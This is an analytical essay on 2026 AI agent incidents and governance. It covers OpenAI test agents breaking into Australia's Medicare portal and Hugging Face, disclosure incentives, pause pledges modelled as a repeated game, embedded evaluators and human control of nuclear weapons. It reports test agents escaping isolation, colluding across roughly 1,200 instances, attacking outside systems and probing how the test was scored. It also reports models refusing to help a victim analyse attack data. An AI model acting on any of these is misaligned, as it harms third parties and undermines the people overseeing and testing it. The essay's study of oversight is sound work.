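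Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and set up a taskforce. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. If so, there was almost no chance of anyone else attributing the breach to OpenAI.

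### Hugging Face and other victims

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

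Hugging Face, unlike Services Australia, noticed the intrusion itself. It reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The National (2026). Its co-founder Clement Delangue said his staff strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. He also said that leading American models had declined to analyse data from the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead (Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*). Refusing service to suspected attackers can therefore also deprive victims of useful help.

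Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, but told the Australian inquiry that it knew of none involving Australian government websites.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. This shows some willingness to disclose, though not always promptly or publicly. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* describes one case that OpenAI discussed publicly only after Reuters had reported it. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

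### What a penalty can deter

Threatening to punish anyone who hacks Medicare would not have prevented the June breach, because no official or employee decided to hack it. A threat could only have influenced earlier decisions, such as how closely to monitor the agents and what to let them access. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said OpenAI could simply have disconnected the computer from the internet. That would have interfered with training, since OpenAI was teaching the model to find information online, but saved copies of websites might have been enough for some of it.

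Existing criminal law is poorly suited to these decisions. Australia prohibits unauthorized access to restricted data. But the lawyer Blaine Hattie pointed out in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent. A prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the company or person who deployed it, which is very difficult if they did not foresee what the agent would do. Head Topics reports that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

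Penalties give operators even less reason to take precautions when discovery is unlikely. In the earlier accident example, precautions cut the chance of a serious accident by 8 percentage points and the operator's expected penalty by about 8.6, assuming a 90 per cent chance that others would identify the operator. If that chance is only 10 per cent, as it might be when the victim notices nothing, the expected penalty falls by only 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 300, or about 1. The penalty would then have to exceed 3,125, instead of 300, to make the operator spend 10 on precautions.

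Inspectors can achieve the same effect with a much smaller fine by penalizing missing precautions directly. If an inspection has a 50 per cent chance of finding that a company skipped them, and a fine always follows, any fine above 20 makes it worth spending 10 on precautions. Inspectors could also fine carelessness that happened to do no damage, which matters because luck largely determines whether an agent reaches a table of statistics or a hospital's computers. But inspectors need to know which precautions are good, and developers are still learning this.

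### Liability, deadlines and duties of states

Developer liability would make a company pay when its system causes harm, and a victim who sues for negligence need not prove that anyone meant to attack. But compensation normally depends on the loss, and Australia's loss was small, so a lawsuit over Medicare would do little to make OpenAI guard against a more serious accident. New York's city council is considering a bill that would let people harmed by AI systems sue developers under certain circumstances, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

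Australia may go further. On 10 November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach, but did not publish the review. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would make it a crime for a developer not to take "reasonable steps" against harm done by its own model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This would largely avoid the problem of intent that Hattie described, since a court could examine the company's precautions instead of what it intended. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

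Albanese also announced a new regulator with power to impose significant penalties and have outsiders evaluate models. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that his announcement was firmer than the review he had accepted, which recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

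Nobody has yet said what the reporting deadline for companies would be. One possible model is Australia's ransomware rule, which gives businesses with annual turnover of at least A$3 million 72 hours to report a ransom payment (Protiviti (2026)). If OpenAI had been given 72 hours from when it found the Medicare breach, it would have had to notify Australia by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, because a reporting deadline does not shorten the time before discovery.

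OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to tell victims. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI had also asked the US Congress in September for mandatory national rules that included incident reporting. A company that intends to report anyway has good reason to want its competitors to be required to do the same.

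American authorities have mostly asked questions. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in August, but could not put AI executives under oath without the support of the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson. *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Senate began its own investigation in September. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

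The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices and generally does not have to prove that a company meant to do harm. This makes it better suited to agent accidents than a criminal court. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of its general rule against such practices, so its main threat is an order that would make later violations expensive.

The European Union has had the power since August to order a model withdrawn from its market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). Australia lacked that power, but it probably would not have helped, because OpenAI never put the Medicare model on the market. Rules that apply only when a company releases a product do not cover the testing stage, when these accidents happened.

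Due diligence would place a duty on the United States because OpenAI is based there. Under the UN norm discussed earlier, that duty begins once a government learns of a wrongful cyber act from its territory. But the intrusion was over long before Australia knew about it, and it is doubtful that a private company's accident counts as a wrongful act under the norm. To prevent another intrusion, the US government would have to supervise developers in advance, which goes well beyond responding to a notice. Albanese complained to Altman, and there is no public sign that he invoked a duty of the US government.

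### Calling an attack an accident

Once governments accept that agents sometimes break into computers on their own, a state could use this as an excuse for a deliberate attack. Kwon told the inquiry that someone could use agents this way by accident or on purpose. A report by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, covers state hackers and also describes unintended actions by agents as a new threat (The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*).

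A government that excuses an attack by saying its AI agent malfunctioned admits where the attack came from, which hackers usually try to hide. Russia, for example, denied responsibility for NotPetya. Claiming an accident is useful mainly to a state whose denial nobody would believe, because it may make others less willing to retaliate.

In the earlier notation, claiming an accident lowers q, the chance of a response, but does not change p. Suppose an attack is worth 100, p is 0.9, q is 0.8 and the penalty is 300. The expected penalty is 216, enough to deter the attack. If the claim would lower q to 0.3, the expected penalty falls to 81 and the attack becomes worthwhile. A duty to pay compensation of 60 even for accidents would add 0.9 × 60, or 54, raising the total to 135, which is enough to deter again. States would have to enforce the compensation, but they could do so without settling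 intent, and an honest government would find it easier to accept than sanctions.

Victims would also find repeated accidents hard to believe. Suppose a victim initially sees a 10 per cent chance that an intrusion was deliberate, and that deliberate attacks reach something of military or political value nine times in ten, while accidents do so once in ten. After one intrusion that reaches such a target, the victim should put the chance of intent at 50 per cent. After a second from the same country, the chance should rise to 90 per cent if the two are independent, though they might not be, since one badly configured test can cause many similar accidents. The Medicare breach looks accidental by this standard, because figures on skin medicines have little value to a foreign government.

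An agent's records are better evidence of intent than its choice of targets. METR could assess what the Hugging Face agents were trying to do because it could study their behaviour and reasoning. A government that wanted to convince others that an intrusion was accidental could offer similar access, including to the instructions people had given the agent. Refusal would look suspicious but would not prove guilt, since the records might reveal how a secret system worked. Someone could also fake the records, or give an agent an innocent-looking task expecting it to break in somewhere useful.

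Prompt notice helps to distinguish an accident from an attack. An attacker wants time to exploit its access, so it would lose much more by warning the victim within days than a company that had an accident would. After 84 days the difference is much smaller, because an attacker might already have taken everything it wanted. The same reasoning would apply to notices sent through the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September.

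### Penalties and disclosure

A severe penalty could persuade a developer to hide an accident. Suppose a hidden accident has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered and brings a penalty of 1,000 if it is. Hiding it costs 50 on average, so a company that cares only about money will report it only if reporting costs less than 50. If the penalty for a reported accident is also 1,000, the company will hide it.

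Cutting every penalty equally would not solve this. If both penalties fell to a tenth, hiding would cost 5 on average and reporting 100, so the company would still keep quiet. Its choice depends on the chance of exposure and on how much less it would pay for a reported accident than for a hidden one. If the chance of exposure rose to 20 per cent and the penalty for hiding stayed at its original level, the government could charge up to 200 for a reported accident and still make reporting worthwhile. One of the New York proposals might raise that chance by giving whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their reports.

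Australia's review recommends exploring protection for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses. The model is the country's "limited use" rule, which restricts what agencies can do with information that a hacked company gives them. The rule makes it harder to use a company's report against it but does not grant immunity. Head Topics reports that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

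American aviation regulators have offered pilots a similar bargain since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The bargain does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with a recent violation on their record. The program has given safety researchers a huge collection of reports on near misses. But pilots have a strong reason to be careful whatever the penalty, because they could die in a crash. An AI developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's computers bears much less of the damage.

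Critics of leniency think penalties for developers are already too light. Walsh told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Dana McKay of RMIT University thinks that leaving the Medicare hack unchallenged would set a poor precedent. Their concern about carelessness is reasonable, because if a reported accident costs a company only 40, the precautions in the earlier example save it just 3.2 (0.08 × 40), even if it reports every accident. Leniency for reports therefore needs to come with inspections and separate fines for companies that fail to take reasonable precautions.

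Personal criminal liability that covered honestly reported accidents might have the opposite effect from the one Walsh wants, because the employees who would have to write the report could themselves face prison. It makes more sense as a penalty for knowingly concealing an accident or falsifying records. OpenAI would not have earned much leniency for its conduct over Medicare under such a system, since it knew about the breach for 30 days before telling anyone in Australia.

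A company can also avoid a reporting deadline by never looking for accidents. OpenAI was under no clear obligation to search its old runs, which now include about 50 petabytes of data. The search costs more than $500,000 a day, and each accident it finds brings embarrassment and perhaps a penalty. A deadline that starts only at discovery would strengthen the incentive not to look. Governments could require developers to keep records of what their agents do online and to check those records regularly. The deadline could then run from the date when a reasonable check would have found the breach. With weekly checks, it would have started in late June for the Medicare breach.

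## Developers' pledges to stop or slow down

Reporting duties begin after something has gone wrong, but the leading AI developers have also promised, several times since 2023, to stop or slow down before their systems become too dangerous. Each worries that a rival will carry on. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot and kept testing it instead of releasing it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the race started anyway, and the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

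### Promises with ways out

In May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and not develop or deploy models that exceeded them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the signatories included a Chinese company and that more organizations joined later.

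Each company set its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and faced no penalty for breaking its commitments. Four developers had agreed at the previous summit, in November 2023, to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had yet to give Britain's AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said in Tech Monitor (2024) that they would obviously need to be accompanied by regulation.

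Some companies then made their promises depend on what others did. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote, and Google DeepMind warned that its own measures might depend on whether the rest of the industry adopted them. Such a clause can work as a threat, since a developer that drops its safeguards knows that others may follow. It can also become an excuse, because the company that invokes it decides whether the rival's safeguards are good enough.

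Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, hoping to press competitors to match it. It promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. When Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, Anthropic had set out only part of what it had promised for the fourth, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision.

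Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The old footnote let Anthropic relax its commitments only if a rival behaved dangerously, while the new policy lets it keep developing if a rival is merely close behind. Two evenly matched developers with this policy would never pause, even if each was willing to pause together with the other.

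*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compared early safety commitments to a first version of a product, which a company can try out and improve as it learns. Letting companies revise their commitments is a sensible way to find out which precautions work, but a rival cannot rely on a promise that the company may rewrite at any time.

### When a joint pause can hold

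A simple repeated game shows what two rival firms would need to rely on each other to pause. In each round, each firm chooses whether to pause or race. They earn 3 each if both pause and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. If they played only once, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. When they play repeatedly, the prospect of losing the higher payoffs from pausing together in later rounds can keep both from racing.

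Suppose each firm threatens to race forever once it catches the other cheating. Let w be the weight a firm puts on the next round, so that earning 1 next round is worth w to it now, earning 1 the round after is worth w², and so on. Pausing forever is then worth 3/(1 − w). If the rival responds in the very next round, a cheat earns 4 once and 1 in every later round. The pause holds when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 4 + w/(1 − w),

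which simplifies to w ≥ 1/3. If the rival takes one round longer to find out, the cheat earns 4 twice. The condition becomes

3/(1 − w) ≥ 4 + 4w + w²/(1 − w),

or w² ≥ 1/3, so w must be at least 0.58. With a delay of five extra rounds, w would have to be at least 0.83.

The threat to race is believable, because a firm whose rival cheats gets 1 by racing and nothing by continuing to pause. A threat to race forever is less believable, because each firm would get 2 less per round than if both paused again. They would be tempted to return to the pause, and a firm that expects to be forgiven has less reason not to cheat.

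A firm that expects a decisive lead gives the future less weight in this calculation, because its rival may never be able to punish it. Let k be the chance that one round of racing alone puts a firm so far ahead that it earns 4 in every later round, whatever the rival does. With prompt detection, the condition for a pause is then

w × (1 − k) ≥ 1/3.

A firm with w = 0.6 will keep the pause if k is zero. If it thinks k is one half, the left side falls to 0.3 and it will race, because it is no more patient than before but now expects to escape punishment half the time. A more elaborate model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, has a similar result, in which a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for an agreement that both sides would rationally keep.

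The firms would also have to agree on what counts as racing. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, two companies could each believe they were keeping to a pause and accuse the other of breaking it.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in favour of slower development. A copy of the signatory list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories on 28 July. Almost a quarter (267) were anonymous, which suggests that some feared the reaction of their employers or colleagues. One commenter, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, called part of the statement "a little vague" and wanted to use the extra time to understand how models work inside and to build up a well-funded group of independent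 auditors.

OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again after further incidents, and told the Associated Press that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

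A company is evidently willing to pause for weeks when its own systems have caused trouble. But neither company made its pause conditional on the other's actions, so these cases are weak evidence that competitors can hold one another to a joint pause.

### Inspectors with staff passes

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies check on one another by each giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Frontier developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access whether or not any other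 developer did.

Embedded evaluators would mainly help detect cheating. In the game, if they reported it one round sooner, the weight needed for a pause would fall from 0.58 to 1/3. They would also make a pause easier to define, because they could read a company's training plans instead of guessing its intentions from its electricity use.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that developers needed to pace frontier development, and pledged to give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reasonably interprets as support for the argument but not for any particular policy.

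President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, commits each company to four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
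- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of these layers obliges a company to pause or slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but said that AI firms should police themselves, Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super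 Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported.

### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is a better fit because it accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought six people could not audit a company that size and would spend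 most of their time keeping up with its documents. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

OpenAI had a worse start, firing three employees in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose well but gave the evaluators far less access than an employee has. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and can speak to only some of the staff.

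None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a rival deciding whether to trust OpenAI, this is the most important omission, because an evaluator could study a model's behaviour well without learning whether the company had broken a pause. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is easier to keep than the pledge because it asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator.

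Anthropic's progress has been fast, even by its own account. On 5 November METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times. Most of that period came before Amodei's proposal, so the estimate does not show that Anthropic broke its word. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed a threshold in its own policy for "dramatic acceleration".

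Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This is an obstacle to mutual checking, because the evidence that would best convince a rival that Anthropic had slowed down might also help the rival speed up. Evaluators can partly solve this problem by reviewing the evidence and publishing only their conclusion, if the rival trusts them.

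On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. It also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The training delay gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, so it was useful whatever other companies did, but it was a modest slowdown. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of a year at double speed would have brought as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

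### What a broken promise costs

In the game, a firm gains 1 by cheating in the first round, so a prompt penalty of more than 1 from outside would remove the temptation unless the firm expected a decisive lead. Customers, employees, governments and courts can penalize a real company, though not always for breaking a promise.

Employees may have the most immediate influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He sees a similar but less regular effect among customers. These are Amodei's own recollections and he benefits from the story, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. The effect is strongest when one company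 does something visibly better than the rest, and it weakens if they all relax their standards together. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company has to stay near the front to influence others' standards, which encourages companies to race.

The US government can impose a much larger penalty. In June 2026 it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before making them available again, as Fortune (2026) reported. It could also withhold contracts from a developer that broke a safety promise. But in August the government declined to publish its voluntary framework for evaluating models, so customers and recruits cannot punish a company for breaking its rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

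Courts can enforce some promises. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fine is small for such companies, and a developer can avoid it by changing its framework first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A company that misleads the public about its safeguards could also face action from the Federal Trade Commission, or from its shareholders if it is publicly traded, as Anthropic has been since November. Shareholders can also complain that a pause lost revenue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more legal room to put safety before profit.

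### Would a joint pause be legal?

American competition law may forbid the agreement that the game requires. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges treat some of these, such as price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They assess others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could regard a joint slowdown as a limit on output. If the court found that the agreement had no other purpose, the companies' safety reasons would probably not help them.

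In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, despite the society's argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not make an exception for itself.

Some critics think the legal suspicion of such agreements is justified. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic wants to raise its rivals' costs by having the state impose on everyone a burden that Anthropic has already accepted. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* expects small companies to suffer most, since they are least able to take on the extra work. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) grants that competition is making AI more dangerous but notes that Amodei's own company is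 winning the race. The game cannot settle this dispute because its payoffs would fit a cartel equally well. Two firms that agree to sell less also earn 3 each instead of 1. The difference is whether the gain comes from avoiding an accident or from charging customers more.

Each company can pause or admit evaluators without an agreement, and Holland & Knight notes that embedding evaluators requires no coordination between competitors. A joint programme of safety research is easier to defend if each company still sets its own timetable. A federal law on cooperative research partly protects such ventures by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason and by limiting the damages they may owe, though it was not written for agreements to slow down.

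Amodei has asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver to allow a joint limit on speed. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours. A waiver would make an agreement legal, but the companies would still choose their own pace, and the agreement would not bind a developer that stayed out.

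Legislation would deal with both problems, and companies are generally allowed to lobby for it together even if it would reduce competition. Amodei thinks regulating all American frontier developers is the most effective method, and in November he proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators and limit the use of AI to build more capable AI. Congress could exempt small developers, which would answer part of the cartel objection, and a regulator rather than the leading company could set the limits. Trump has so far preferred to let the companies police themselves.

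## Human control over nuclear weapons and major cyberattacks

Amodei hoped that limits among companies would lead to an agreement between governments. When President Biden and President Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest limit on AI that rival great powers have accepted so far without a disaster prompting it, but it is very narrow. American and Chinese experts have since proposed similar rules for cyberattacks, where both governments would give up more by holding back.

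### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Washington proposes limiting any capability. The Geneva meeting produced no agreement, and the two sides did not hold another round.

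The nuclear question was easier, partly because governments and outside experts had already worked on it. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States declared that humans would control all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shortly before the Geneva talks, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. An unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019, had also agreed that humans should control nuclear launches. Brookings (2025) noted that the two presidents then endorsed the principle. The experts may deserve some credit, but the American government was already pressing for the same thing.

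The commitment is one sentence in The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said the two countries had never made such a statement before. It was also China's first statement of the kind, according to WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting also stated the commitment, so Beijing did more than leave an American red line unchallenged.

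### Why both governments could accept it

Neither president gave up anything he wanted. American policy already required a human decision. China's leaders keep tight personal control over their nuclear forces and would hardly want to hand that control to a computer program. China also says it would never use nuclear weapons first, which reduces its need to launch within minutes. Neither country had to dismantle weapons or admit inspectors. In the earlier notation, G was close to zero, as it was for blinding lasers.

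Governments may not always leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to humans. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. The designers considered a fully automatic version, but the version that entered service reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. A government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might also consider full automation.

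### One function out of five

The United States divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes these functions from the wider network of sensors and communications that supports them. The Lima statement by the United States and China covers only the decision. The Los Angeles Times later greatly overstated this commitment, describing the two countries as having agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether.

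The Lima statement's most important omission is early warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm and told his superiors so. His job was to assess warnings and pass them on, and he had no authority to launch anything. A government could replace him with an AI system today and still comply with the Lima statement, although doing so would probably breach the Western declaration of 2022, which also covers actions that inform the decision to use nuclear weapons.

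Requiring a human decision is a weak safeguard if the human simply believes the machine. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an attack once every ten years. If officials check each report against independent evidence and catch 99 false alarms in 100, one will get through every 1,000 years on average. If they accept nine in ten reports without checking, one will get through about every 11 years, even though people still make the decision. Psychologists call the tendency to trust machines too readily automation bias. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) describes it as a promising subject for cooperation because neither country can assume that its own officers are immune. The danger is greatest under launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, because leaders may have only minutes to decide.

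AI can also influence the decision to use nuclear weapons by recommending options. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) cites research in which some language models, including one from DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear use in simulated crises. It also describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. If that account is right, the most serious known AI incident of this kind involved intelligence reporting, which the Lima statement does not cover.

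Nuclear-armed states are already integrating AI into these systems, according to Yuan (2026), so they would probably reject a ban on all AI in them. Such a ban might also be undesirable. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that integrating AI brings opportunities as well as risks. For example, a system that recognized a false alarm faster than Petrov did would give leaders more time. A more useful rule would specify which warnings people must confirm and what independent evidence they must use. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, wanted President Trump to reaffirm human control and hand such details to working-level experts.

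The Lima statement also provides for no inspections, so neither country has to show the other how it makes nuclear decisions. It sets no penalty for a violation, and neither country said how it would respond to one.

### The United Nations vote and a public appeal

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution asked more of nuclear-armed states than the Lima statement had, calling for human control over these systems as well as the launch decision, and for governments to publish policies to that effect. Such resolutions are not binding, so the opponents could have voted for it without changing their policies. But a government can endorse human control in a statement it helped to write and still object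 to countries without nuclear weapons telling it how to run its command network.

A public appeal that September, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, had been more ambitious. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain AI uses and behaviours, with strong enforcement. The organizers gave nuclear command as a possible example but left the choice of red lines to governments. This made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but governments still had to agree on what to prohibit, which was the hardest part of the negotiation.

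Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, has conceded that a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. He told an audience in Beijing that countries nonetheless broadly agree on some principles, including human control over the use of force, according to the South China Morning Post.

### The expert proposals of September 2026

Two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, tried to turn that principle into more specific rules in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. They worried that an AI system might attack a nuclear command network by mistake. The system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered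 the attack.

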